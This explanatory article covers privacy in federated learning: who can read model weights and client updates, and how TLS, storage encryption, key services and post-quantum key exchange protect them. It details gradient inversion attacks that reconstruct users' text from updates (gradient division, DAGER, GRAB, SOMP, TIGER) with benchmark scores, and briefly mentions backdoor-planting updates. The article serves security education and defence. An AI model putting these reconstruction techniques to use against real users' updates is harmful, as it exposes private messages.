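# Keeping model weights and updates secret from server operators and from inference attacks

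## What passes between server and device, and who might read it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. A central server sends out the model, each device trains it on its own user's text, photos or speech, and the device sends back only the resulting change to the model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name, and Google later used it for next-word prediction in its Android keyboard. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) also describes production systems at Apple and Meta. The participants, or clients, can also be organisations. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a consortium of banks that wants to train a fraud detector.

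The model is a long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the data. The server sends the weights to a client, and the client sends back a change to them, called its update. Raw data never leaves the client, but somebody may want to read the weights or the updates. Updates are computed from private data and can reveal it. The weights may be among the most valuable things the model's owner has. They also reach devices when a company ships a finished model inside a phone app, with no training involved.

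### One round of training

The server starts round $t$ with weights $\theta_t$ and samples from the available clients; phones usually qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Each selected client downloads $\theta_t$ and a training program, runs the program on its local data and returns an update. The server averages the updates, uses the average to move the weights to $\theta_{t+1}$, and starts again with a new sample. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives typical figures of 50 to 5,000 phones per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

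The simplest version is FedSGD, short for federated stochastic gradient descent. Let $F_k(\theta)$ be the average loss, a measure of the model's error, on the $n_k$ training examples that client $k$ holds. The gradient of $F_k$ has one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Client $k$ computes its gradient once, and the server takes one step in the opposite direction:

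$$g_k = \nabla F_k(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $n$ is the total number of examples the round's clients hold. A client with twice as much data therefore counts twice as much.

FedSGD needs a great many rounds, and phones have slow uplinks. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, has each client do more work before it reports. The client starts from $\theta^k = \theta_t$, splits its data into small batches, and takes a step for every batch $b$, often going through the whole dataset several times:

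$$\theta^k \leftarrow \theta^k - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta^k; b)$$

The server then averages the clients' finished weights, which comes to the same thing as adding the average of their changes:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \theta^k = \theta_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(\theta^k - \theta_t)$$

In one experiment by McMahan and colleagues, each client held 600 images of handwritten digits and trained on them five times per round in batches of ten, for a total of 300 local steps. The model reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds, compared with 626 for FedSGD. When most clients had examples of only two digits, the gain was smaller, and the model took 229 rounds compared with 483 for FedSGD.

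FedAvg also gives an eavesdropper less direct information about any single training example than FedSGD does, though it still gives some. A FedSGD update is a single gradient, computed at weights the server already knows. A FedAvg update is the sum of many gradients, and the client computes all but the first at intermediate weights it never shares.

### Two secrets with different owners

McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the raw data behind it, but an update within that limit can still reveal a lot. Their largest language model had 4,950,544 weights, and they capped each client at 5,000 words of text, so an update held nearly a thousand numbers for every word. They also note that if a model's inputs record which words a text contains, only the words the user typed produce non-zero entries in the gradient, so anyone who reads the gradient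 can list them. Reconstructing training data from an update is called gradient inversion.

Users want to keep their updates from the server, and the company running the server may want to keep the model weights from users. Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury (2026) treat these as separate goals in *NOMAI*, with data privacy for users and weight privacy for the server. They find that most single-server systems that scale to many users protect the data but send the weights to every participant in readable form. Training one model can involve between a hundred thousand and ten million phones, so weights shared this way are hardly secret, since any participant with full control of a phone can copy them.

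Sometimes the clients own the model, rather than the company that runs the server. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) considers commercial projects in which the clients own the model jointly and have handed the averaging to a server they do not trust. Those clients all hold the weights and want to hide them from the server, which is the reverse of the situation that Sun and colleagues address. A method that solves one of these problems may be useless for the other, so a claim that a model stays private is incomplete unless it specifies who owns the model and who must not see it.

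Keeping the weights secret also helps protect the updates, because an attacker who wants to decode an update usually needs the weights at which the client computed it. Trained weights also contain traces of their training data, so a thief who wanted only the model may get some of its users' data too.

### Seven people who might be looking

The table sets out what each adversary can reach in plain federated learning, before anyone adds protection.

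| Adversary | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Weights going out and updates coming back, if the link is unencrypted | Nothing by listening alone; messages in both directions from a position between the two ends |
| Thief of stored files | Whatever was on the disk or backup: usually weights, plus any updates the server kept | Nothing |
| Another client | The weights in every round it joins | Its own update |
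| Honest-but-curious operator | All weights and every client's update | Nothing |
| Malicious operator | All weights and every client's update | The weights each client receives, the choice of clients, the server's code |
| Host with physical access | The memory and disks of the server machines | The machines and the software that starts on them |
| Person who can only query the model | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Nothing |

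Encryption hides much of what an eavesdropper could otherwise read. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) lists weights, biases (the constants a model adds at each layer) and gradients among the things an attacker can take from the connection, especially if it is unencrypted. How much a thief can steal from the server depends more on what the server keeps. McMahan and colleagues note that a server has no reason to store an update once it has applied it. Deleting the update protects it from anyone who breaks in later, but not from someone who was already reading the server's memory when it arrived.

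Another client never receives anyone else's update, but it does receive the weights before and after a round, and the difference between the two is the average update. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, showed that a participant can use such exchanges to infer that an exact data point, such as a specific location, is in other participants' training data. Their attacker could also tell when a particular person first appeared in the photos that others were using to train a gender classifier, though the classifier had nothing to do with identity. The danger varies a lot with the setting. A phone will probably take part in a training task only once, among hundreds or thousands of others, whereas a hospital in a group of ten can take part in every round and watch the weights change.

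Security proofs depend heavily on assumptions about the operator. An honest-but-curious operator follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn all it can from the messages it receives. Daly and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot write and deploy new code on the server but can store every message and analyse it later. This description covers an employee who reads the logs, but not an employer who decides to cheat.

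A malicious operator may break the protocol in any way that helps. It can alter the weights before sending them, so that the returned update exposes more. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) includes attacks that first alter a model's weights or biases, as well as attacks that work from the gradients of an unmodified model. The operator can also invent clients. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can defeat a rule that the server may see only a sum over many users. The operator enters one real user and fills the remaining places with fake users whose values are all zero, so the sum equals the real user's value. This is called a Sybil attack, and it doesn't require breaking any encryption. It matters in practice because secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the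 server only the sum of the updates, is one of the main defences in use, and Daly and colleagues state its guarantee for an honest-but-curious server.

Many operators rent their machines, so the data centre that hosts them might also be able to read what the server handles. Eichner and colleagues treat the data centre as a separate party because it typically runs the underlying operating system and has direct access to the processors and memory. Chip makers offer enclaves, hardware-isolated areas of memory, to keep the data centre out. Eichner and colleagues' design relies on enclaves, but they say it does not defend against attacks that need physical access to the hardware.

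The attacker with the least access can only query the finished model. Copying a model's weights or behaviour through such queries is called model extraction. NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, discusses it mainly as a threat to companies that sell access to models in the cloud. When the model is on a phone, a user with partial control of the device may be limited to queries, but one with full control can read the weights.

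One party can hold several of these roles. A company that runs its server in its own data centre is both operator and host, and the basic protocol doesn't stop it from enrolling a few thousand phones as clients. Careful designs therefore specify a combination of roles, such as a server that reads everything it receives and controls a given fraction of the clients.

### Reading and tampering

Confidentiality means that the wrong people cannot read something, and integrity means that they cannot change it unnoticed. Encryption keeps an update confidential but gives little assurance that the client computed it honestly. NIST describes how a compromised client can send an update that plants a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify any input containing a chosen trigger. A server that sees individual updates can at least look for odd ones, but it needs another check once the users' privacy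 protections hide them. The protocol from Sun and colleagues tests whether each gradient is well formed, for example whether its overall size is under a limit, without showing the gradient to the server.

A server can send clients a model that is not the true average. Liao and colleagues give clients a way to detect this, assuming the clients follow the protocol and do not help the server cheat.

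In federated learning, a server operator who tampers with the model's weights is often trying to read users' data. A defence that assumes every party sends what it should can therefore fail to protect confidentiality as well as integrity.

### What a perfectly secret computation gives away

A computation that leaks nothing but its output can still reveal an input through that output. Suppose two colleagues want to know their average salary without revealing their own, so they use a machine that takes both figures, prints the average and leaks nothing else. If the average is 60,000, the colleague who earns 50,000 can double it and subtract their own salary to learn that the other earns 70,000.

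In federated learning with two clients, both receive the average of their trained weights as the new weights. If they hold equal amounts of data, each can double the average and subtract its own weights to recover the other's exactly, however well the protocol hid the calculation.

Larger groups help, but only to a limited extent. If 100 people earn 60,000 on average, and the average rises to 60,500 when one more person joins, anyone who sees both averages can work out that the newcomer earns 110,500. Eichner and colleagues describe how an operator can do this deliberately, by running an analysis with and without a target's data and subtracting one result from the other.

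The updates and the trained model therefore need different protections. NIST uses "input privacy" to mean keeping the updates hidden while the server combines them. Secure aggregation and enclaves are used for this. "Output privacy" means limiting what the trained model reveals about its training data. Membership inference, or determining whether a given record or person was in that data, is an attack on the output and can work even if nobody saw the updates. NIST gives the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where taking part is itself sensitive. The main defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's data can change the distribution of the outputs only by a limited amount.

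Neither kind of protection can replace the other. Secure aggregation would have let the two colleagues compute their average, but it would not have prevented the subtraction. If the server adds the noise for differential privacy itself, the published model may be safe to release, but the operator could read every update before the noise was added.

The terminology is not settled, either. Liao and colleagues use "output privacy" to mean hiding the trained model from the server, so a system could have output privacy in their sense and still let each client infer what was in the others' data.

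## Encryption in transit and in storage

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web pages, also protects weights and updates as they travel between a phone and a server. It encrypts them into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. The phone and the server both have the key, so an eavesdropper on the network learns little, but the server's operator can read everything.

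### How a TLS connection works

Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* describes how two parties without a shared secret can establish a private channel, even though anyone on the network can read their first messages.

1. **Key exchange.** The client generates a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$, where $g$ is a public value in a suitable mathematical group. The server generates $b$ and sends $g^b$. Each side raises what it received to its own secret power, and both get the same result:

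$$(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^{ab}$$

An eavesdropper sees $g^a$ and $g^b$, but an ordinary computer cannot feasibly compute $g^{ab}$ from them. Both sides derive encryption keys from $g^{ab}$ and encrypt everything they send afterwards. In practice the group usually comes from an elliptic curve.

2. **Certificate.** The client might have exchanged keys with an impostor who is also connected to the real server and passes messages between the two. To rule this out, the server sends a certificate, in which an authority the client trusts vouches that a public key belongs to a certain domain name. The server also signs the whole handshake with the matching private key. An impostor can copy the certificate but cannot sign a handshake that contains the impostor's own $g^b$.

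3. **Authenticated encryption.** The sender cuts its data into records of at most 16,384 bytes and encrypts each one so that the receiver can detect any change. The calculation includes the record's position in the sequence, so the receiver also rejects repeated or reordered records.

At four bytes per weight, an uncompressed update for McMahan and colleagues' largest language model takes 19.8 megabytes, which is split into 1,209 records. If an attacker flips one bit in any record, the receiver closes the connection.

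Both sides use fresh secrets for each connection and should erase them afterwards, so that someone who later steals the server's private key cannot decrypt updates already sent, though they can impersonate the server. This property is called forward secrecy. A client that reconnects using only a stored key loses this protection.

TLS also lets a returning client send data in its first message to save time. An attacker can record such a message and send it again, so a server that accepted updates this way might count the same user's data twice. Rescorla forbids applications from using this feature unless their designers have specified which messages are safe to repeat.

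### Where the protection ends

TLS protects data only between the two endpoints. The server decrypts each record on arrival, which leaves the unencrypted update in the memory of a machine the operator controls. An honest-but-curious operator can log it there without interfering with TLS.

The TLS connection may not end at the training server, because many companies put another firm's content delivery network in front of their servers. If that provider ends the connection itself, it can read both the weights and the updates. The IETF's *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* describes a setup in which the provider instead passes the connection on to the company's own server and cannot read its contents.

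The phone decrypts the weights when it receives them, so TLS does not hide them from the phone's owner. TLS requires the server to prove its identity but makes this optional for the client. If the operator adds no check of its own, anyone who can imitate the app can enrol and download the weights over an encrypted connection. The fake clients in a Sybil attack can connect in the same way.

TLS also relies on the app to check the certificate. Rescorla leaves it to the people who build on the protocol to decide how to interpret certificates, and an app that accepts any certificate will encrypt its updates to any server that answers, including an attacker's.

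### Stored checkpoints and update logs

Training can take days, so the server regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from which it can resume after a crash. It may also store updates until enough clients have reported, or log them to help engineers find faults. TLS does not protect this stored data, so the operator has to encrypt it separately.

The simplest way to encrypt stored files is to encrypt the whole disk with a key that the server loads when it starts. A thief who removes the drive gets only ciphertext. But the server decrypts files for any program with permission to read them, so a logged-in employee or an intruder who has taken over the training program sees unencrypted files. A backup that copies those files elsewhere needs its own encryption.

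A key service is a separate system that holds the encryption keys and controls who may use them. An intruder who copies the stored files must also get the service to approve a request to use the keys, and the service can log that request. If the operator's own administrators can grant themselves access, the service protects against thieves and perhaps lone employees, but not against the operator. If another organisation runs the service, the operator needs that organisation's help to use the keys.

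Google's *On-Device Personalization Federated Compute Server*, a design for training on Android phones, divides this power further. Several parties own the key services, and they may split each key by Shamir secret sharing, in which a set number of shares rebuilds the key and fewer reveal nothing about it. These keys protect the stored updates and any sums that might still be private. The design treats the model's weights as non-private because the server has already added noise for differential privacy. That may be reasonable for the users, but a company that wants to hide its weights from the cloud host would need further protection.

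Clients can also keep the key themselves. This works well for storage, since clients who jointly own a model could leave encrypted checkpoints on a server they do not trust. However, that server could not average their updates, because data under ordinary encryption must be decrypted before anyone can do arithmetic on it.

Destroying a key makes every copy of the data it protects unreadable, including forgotten backups. Eichner and colleagues report that Apple's federated learning system uses new keys for each round, which would allow this. They add that Apple has not published the source code of the client or the server, so outsiders cannot verify how it handles the keys.

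### Encrypting an update to somebody else's key

To keep an update from the operator, the client can encrypt it to a third party before uploading it. The third party has a public key $pk$, which anyone may use to encrypt, and a private key that only it can use to decrypt. Public-key encryption is slow and suits short messages, so the client combines it with a fast ordinary cipher. It generates a random one-time key $K$, encrypts the update $u$ with $K$, and then encrypts, or "wraps", $K$ with the public key:

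$$c_1 = \mathrm{Enc}_K(u), \qquad c_2 = \mathrm{Wrap}_{pk}(K)$$

The client uploads $c_1$ and $c_2$ and erases $K$. The recipient unwraps $K$ with the private key, then decrypts the update with $K$. In this scheme, called hybrid encryption, the slow public-key step covers a key of perhaps 32 bytes instead of 19.8 megabytes, and the recipient can give someone else access by wrapping $K$ again under another public key. Storage systems often use a similar scheme, encrypting each file with a separate key and wrapping all of those keys with a master key.

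In Google's design, the phone downloads a public key from the key services, trains the model, encrypts its update and uploads it to a server that can store the update but not read it. The key services release the private key only to software that has proved what code it is running, a proof that requires enclaves.

The phone must have the right public key. An operator that can substitute its own key can read the updates without the user noticing. Fetching the key directly from an independent service makes this harder, but often the operator also writes the app and could release a version that uses a different key.

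Hybrid encryption also lacks the forward secrecy of TLS. The private key has to exist for as long as anyone needs to decrypt the stored updates, and anyone who steals it can decrypt all of them. Frequently replacing the key pair limits how many updates one stolen key can decrypt.

### One update sent three ways

Suppose a phone trains a keyboard model on messages that mention a medicine, and the update reveals which words the user typed. The phone uploads over TLS, and the server stores what it receives until the round ends. In case (a), the server uses an unencrypted disk. In case (b), it encrypts the disk with a key it holds. In case (c), the phone encrypts the update before uploading it, using a key held by an independent organisation.

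| Who can read the update? | (a) TLS, ordinary disk | (b) TLS, encrypted disk | (c) Outside key, then TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | No | No | No |
| Thief of the disk | Yes | No | No |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Host with physical access | Yes | Yes, from memory | No |
| Outside key holder | No | No | Only with a copy of the ciphertext |

The disk encryption in case (b) stops only the thief. Case (c) keeps out the operator and the host as long as the key holder does not help them. It also gives the update a second layer of encryption on the network, so an eavesdropper who broke the TLS connection would still find ciphertext. But someone has to decrypt the update before it can be averaged, and whoever controls that step can read it unless a further defence prevents this.

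### What encryption leaves visible

An observer who cannot read an update can still see its length, when it was sent and which address it came from. Rescorla notes that TLS does not hide the length of messages, and that a message is particularly easy to identify when there are only a few possibilities. If an app trains three models of different sizes, an observer can tell from the length of an update which one a phone is training.

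If every phone sends its full update, the length of the update doesn't depend on the user's data. But a phone on a slow connection might send only the nonzero entries. In a model where those entries correspond to the words a user typed, the length roughly shows how many different words there were. Padding every update to the same size prevents this leak but uses up some or all of the bandwidth saved.

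Upload timing can reveal how much data a phone holds. A phone with twice as many examples takes twice as many training steps, so it uploads later than an otherwise identical phone. Differences in hardware and network speed make this inference less reliable.

Even when updates are encrypted to an outside key, the operator can see who took part because its server still receives the connections. Eichner and colleagues exclude attacks based on message sizes and timing from the scope of their design. Dummy traffic can disguise some of these patterns, but Rescorla expects strong defences of this kind to slow connections and increase traffic.

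Encryption in transit and in storage does not protect weights and updates during computation. An ordinary averaging program works on unencrypted numbers, so anyone who can read the machine's memory can copy them. Secure aggregation, enclaves and homomorphic encryption are each designed to prevent this.

### Recording traffic now to decrypt it later

An eavesdropper can record an encrypted connection today and try to decrypt it later. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the secret numbers in an elliptic-curve key exchange from the values the two sides sent in the open. Forward secrecy does not prevent this, because the attacker can recalculate the secrets after they have been erased.

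In federated learning, such an attacker's recording of one phone's traffic can contain both the weights the phone downloaded and the update it computed from them, which are what gradient inversion usually needs. The weights may have little commercial value in fifteen years, but exposing a medical detail from someone's messages could still do harm.

The remedy is a key exchange that quantum computers are not expected to break. In *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues combine the elliptic-curve exchange with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method that NIST has standardised. The client sends a one-time ML-KEM public key, and the server uses it to send back a random secret. Both sides then derive their encryption keys from this secret and the elliptic-curve secret, so an attacker has to break both methods. Cryptographers use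 "hybrid" both for this combination and for the separate technique of wrapping a one-time key.

The most widely used version of ML-KEM adds 2,272 bytes to each connection, about 0.01% of the size of the example update. Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM. Engineers have been slower to replace the signatures in certificates, because a future quantum computer cannot impersonate a server in a connection that has already ended.

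Switching to a newer public-key method protects only new traffic. If the client wrapped the keys for stored updates with an older method, it needs to wrap them again with the newer one, but this does not protect copies that someone has already taken.

### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that solves some such problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. The speed-up appears as the blocks that make up a lattice grow very large, but ML-KEM keeps its blocks at a fixed size of 256 and gains strength by using more of them.

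The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found no practical threat to ML-KEM. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far out of reach. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. The group advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort. On December 2, Apple and Google, which both run federated learning, backed a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The next day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to speed up the transition.

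CIRG also expects researchers to improve the attack soon. An attacker can record an update sent today, so its encryption has to withstand the best attack available in ten or twenty years. The elliptic-curve half of the combined exchange would still help if someone broke ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but not against a practical version of Anthropic's attack, since anyone with the quantum computer to run it could probably break the elliptic curve too.

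For now, CIRG recommends the highest security level each application can support. Kwiatkowski and colleagues define a stronger combination for TLS in which each side sends 1,665 bytes to agree on a key. This is negligible compared with a 19.8-megabyte update.

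## What a single update reveals about its sender

Once the server has decrypted a client's update, its operator knows the model's design, the weights it sent out and the change the client computed from them, but not the client's data. Local training computes the update from the weights and the data, so the operator can try to reverse that calculation to recover the messages or photos the client trained on.

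In gradient inversion, a server operator reconstructs a client's training data from the update the client sent. An honest-but-curious operator already receives everything the attack needs, and the client cannot detect it. In the simplest case, where the update comes from one example and the model's first layer is fully connected with a bias, the operator can recover the input by dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its nonzero bias gradient.

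### Dividing one gradient by another

A neuron in a linear layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a bias $b$:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b$$

Let $\delta = \partial \ell / \partial z$ be the rate at which the loss $\ell$ rises as $z$ rises. A small increase in $w_i$ changes $z$ by $x_i$ times as much, and a small increase in $b$ changes $z$ by the same amount. The chain rule then gives the gradient for each weight and for the bias:

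$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = \delta x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta$$

Suppose the client's input is $x = (2, -1, 3)$ and $\delta = 0.5$. The client reports a weight gradient of $(1, -0.5, 1.5)$ and a bias gradient of $0.5$. The operator divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets $(2, -1, 3)$, the exact input. It doesn't need the correct label, the loss or even the weights.

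A batch of several examples makes this harder, because the client adds or averages their gradients. If a second input $(0, 1, 1)$ has the same $\delta$, the summed weight gradient is $(1, 0, 2)$ and the summed bias gradient is $1$. The division now gives only the average of the two inputs, $(1, 0, 2)$. But many neurons switch off for some inputs. If this neuron is off for the second input, that input's $\delta$ is zero and the division again gives the first input exactly.

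A layer with thousands of neurons offers many such chances, and a malicious operator can alter the weights to create more. *ARES* (2026) presents an active attack that works on large batches and, unlike some earlier attacks, doesn't require changing the model's architecture.

In a deeper layer, the division gives only the previous layer's output. Most modern models also don't begin with a layer this simple, so attackers usually have to search for the model's input.

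### Searching for data that fits the gradient

The operator cannot easily reverse a whole network, but it can run one forwards. It starts with random data $x'$ and a guessed label $y'$, computes the gradient they would produce at the weights $\theta_t$, and compares it with the gradient $g$ that the client sent. It then adjusts the guess slightly to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats this thousands of times. In other words, it looks for

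$$\underset{x',\,y'}{\arg\min}\; D\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_t; x', y'),\; g\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two gradients are.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (DLG, 2019), using straight-line distance for $D$. Geiping and colleagues (2020) instead compared the directions of the gradients, ignoring their length. Very different images can produce similar gradients, so later attackers also favoured guesses that looked like natural photographs. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) traces how researchers then extended the method to large batches, to updates collected over many rounds, and to text.

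Text is harder to search for than images because an optimiser can't change words gradually, as it can pixel values. Instead, the attacker can adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens (words or pieces of words), and then pick the real token nearest to each result. This often finds some of the right words but puts them in the wrong order, because a token's embedding affects the gradient more than its position does.

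### Which tokens the client used

A language model looks up embeddings in a table with one row per token. Only the rows for tokens in the client's text have a non-zero gradient, so the operator can see which tokens the client used. McMahan and colleagues noted the same leak for inputs that record which words appear in a text.

The client can close this leak by freezing the table, which means leaving those rows untrained and sending no gradient for them. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* that this does not make the model less useful. But the other layers can also reveal the tokens.

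Suppose a text has $T$ tokens, and the model represents each one by a vector $x_t$ with $d$ entries. This number $d$ is the model's hidden dimension. If $\delta_t$ is the error signal for token $t$, the gradient of a linear layer's weights is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\, \delta_t^{\top}$$

Every column of $G$ is a weighted sum of the token vectors, so it lies in their span, the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) states that the columns together span this whole set provided that $T$ is smaller than $d$ and the $T$ error signals are linearly independent.

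DAGER, an attack that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, measures how far each vocabulary token's vector lies from the span of the first layer's gradient. If the distance is almost zero, the token probably occurred in the sender's text. DAGER then tests sequences of those tokens against the second layer's gradient to find their order.

With $d = 3$, for example, a text's token vectors might be $(2, -1, 3)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, which span a plane. A third candidate, $(0, 1, 1)$, lies about 1.15 away from the plane, so DAGER rejects it. If the text also contains that token, the three vectors span all of three-dimensional space. Every token in the vocabulary then has distance zero, so the test cannot reject any of them.

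The same happens in a real model once the number of independent token vectors reaches the hidden dimension $d$. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, $d$ is 768, which two texts of 512 tokens each can exceed.

### Three newer attacks on text

GRAB, SOMP and TIGER each address a weakness of the earlier methods. Their designers score them with ROUGE, which measures the overlap between the recovered text and the original. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words or tokens, ROUGE-2 counts matching adjacent pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order. A score of 100 means a perfect match.

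GRAB, an attack by Feng and colleagues, alternates between two searches. One adjusts the embeddings to match the gradient, and the other tries the recovered tokens in different orders and keeps the arrangements that fit best. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random part of the network at each step. The attacker doesn't know which parts were switched off in the client's model, so GRAB searches for those along with the text.

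The researchers tested GRAB mainly on BERT, a model for classifying text, with a frozen embedding table and dropout switched on. In one example, DLG turned the sentence "mary is shorter than five feet" into "broken.meries youth area finals", while GRAB recovered the sentence in full. The search for dropout matters most in large models. On the larger version of BERT, GRAB's ROUGE-1 score for single sentences was 70.2 with this search and 14.3 without it, before the researchers tuned the settings.

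**SOMP.** Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, aim at clients that average the gradients of many long texts. Their attack has three stages:

1. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how well it fits the first layer's gradient and keeps the best 960 to 3,200, depending on the batch size. A transformer's attention layers consist of parallel parts called heads, and SOMP scores each token against several of them separately.
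2. It assembles these tokens into candidate sentences, favouring fluent ones that also fit the gradient of the second layer.
3. It computes the gradient each candidate would have produced, then picks a small set of candidates whose gradients add up to the one observed.

SOMP's third stage lets it separate texts that DAGER tends to blend together, and removing that stage hurt the results most. On film reviews with GPT-J-6B and a batch of eight, SOMP scored 88.4 on ROUGE-1 and 73.5 on ROUGE-2, while DAGER scored 69.3 and 39.2. With the smaller GPT-2, one configuration took 16 minutes to attack a batch of 16 reviews on a single consumer graphics card.

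**TIGER**, by Kalikman and colleagues, keeps DAGER's idea of a span but drops the pass-or-fail test. It gradually adjusts the embeddings until the vectors those embeddings produce in the first 15 layers lie as close as possible to the spans of those layers' gradients. A token that noise pushes slightly outside one span can still be the best fit overall.

In a decoder, a model that reads from left to right, each vector depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so TIGER recovers one token at a time. In an encoder, every token affects every other, so the attack has to search for the whole batch at once. To keep the attack from finding the same sentence several times, Kalikman and colleagues also require the recovered vectors to cover the whole span. Without this requirement, the ROUGE-1 score on an encoder fell from 72.2 to 41.4.

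The table gives some of the results without added noise. The batch size is the number of texts behind one gradient.

| Attack | Model | Client's text | Batch size | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB | BERT-base | Sentences of 5–9 words | 1 | 87.7 |
| GRAB | BERT-base | Sentences of 5–9 words | 32 | 54.9 |
| GRAB | BERT-base | Sentences of 5–9 words | 128 | 39.7 |
| SOMP | GPT-J-6B | Film reviews | 1 | 99.5 |
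| SOMP | GPT-J-6B | Film reviews | 8 | 88.4 |
| TIGER | Gemma-3-4B (decoder) | Passages of 16 tokens | 1 | 98.8 |
| TIGER | Gemma-3-4B (decoder) | Passages of 16 tokens | 8 | 92.2 |
| TIGER | EmbeddingGemma-300M (encoder) | Passages of 16 tokens | 16 | 60.3 |

The rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the models, the texts and the attackers' starting knowledge differ. TIGER needs the batch size and the length of each text. When Feng and colleagues withheld both the labels and the exact lengths from GRAB, its score at a batch size of 32 fell only from 54.9 to 53.8.

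### Does realistic training defeat these attacks?

Sceptics object that researchers test gradient inversion under conditions that are rare among real clients. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) acknowledges this about its own image experiments, most of which use one image, one local training step and known labels, on targets chosen because they are vulnerable. Such results show how bad the leak can get but provide little evidence about the typical client. Recent work has answered some parts of this objection much better than others.

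Most of these attacks assume FedSGD, where the update is a single gradient. Li and Li also tested SOMP on federated averaging, where the update combines many local steps, using GPT-2 and sentences from film reviews. SOMP scored 99.1 on ROUGE-1 after the client made two passes through its data, and 95.7 after 20 passes.

The step size probably explains much of this. Clients that fine-tune a pretrained model usually take very small steps, so the weights hardly move and the total change is close to a sum of gradients at the starting weights. SOMP's score fell from 99.8 to 94.5 when the learning rate rose tenfold. A client that trains a new model from scratch takes much larger steps, so these results may not apply to it.

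An attacker can also imitate the client's local steps during the search. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tests this on image models, with clients that train in batches of four or eight and make only one or two passes over their data. Imitating the steps improved one attack's reconstructed images by 2.27 to 2.75 decibels, which cuts the squared pixel error by 41% to 47%.

Computing an update from a batch of 128 examples no longer guarantees that the data stays private, but it still makes recovery harder. GRAB's ROUGE-2 score at that batch size was only 13.6, so it recovered many words but few phrases. Li and Li report that SOMP recovers meaningful text from batches of up to 128 film reviews, on both GPT-J-6B and the newer Qwen3-8B. On batches of 16 in other languages, its score with Qwen3-8B ranged from 72.8 for French to 84.4 for Chinese. For images, *ARES* notes that one class of earlier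 attacks usually fails on batches larger than 64, a limit its own active attack is meant to overcome.

A text's length alone offers little protection. DAGER scored 99.2 on single film reviews, and its results fell only when the client batched several reviews together. The total number of tokens in the batch matters more, because the model's hidden dimension limits how many DAGER can handle. TIGER has the same limit, and its tests on Gemma-3-4B stop at 128 tokens, far below that model's hidden dimension of 2,560. SOMP is less dependent on this limit because it uses the spans only to rank candidates and makes its final choice by matching whole gradients. However, it does not guarantee recovery and may discard a correct token in the first stage.

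**Added noise.** DAGER fails when the gradient is changed even slightly. When Kalikman and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to each entry of the gradient, DAGER's score fell to zero. Storing the gradients at 16-bit precision also reduced DAGER's score to zero, but lowered TIGER's only from 99.1 to 94.5. With noise of $10^{-3}$, TIGER still scored 71.1 on a single passage, but only 19.4 on a batch of eight.

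These tests used less noise than a client could add without losing much accuracy. Kalikman and colleagues also measured how noise affects Gemma's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and found little loss until the noise exceeded $10^{-2}$, ten times the strongest level they attacked. The trade-off between privacy and accuracy was worse for BERT. Feng and colleagues raised the noise until the model was nearly useless, and GRAB still recovered a substantial amount of text at almost every level. None of these experiments used enough noise to give a meaningful differential privacy guarantee.

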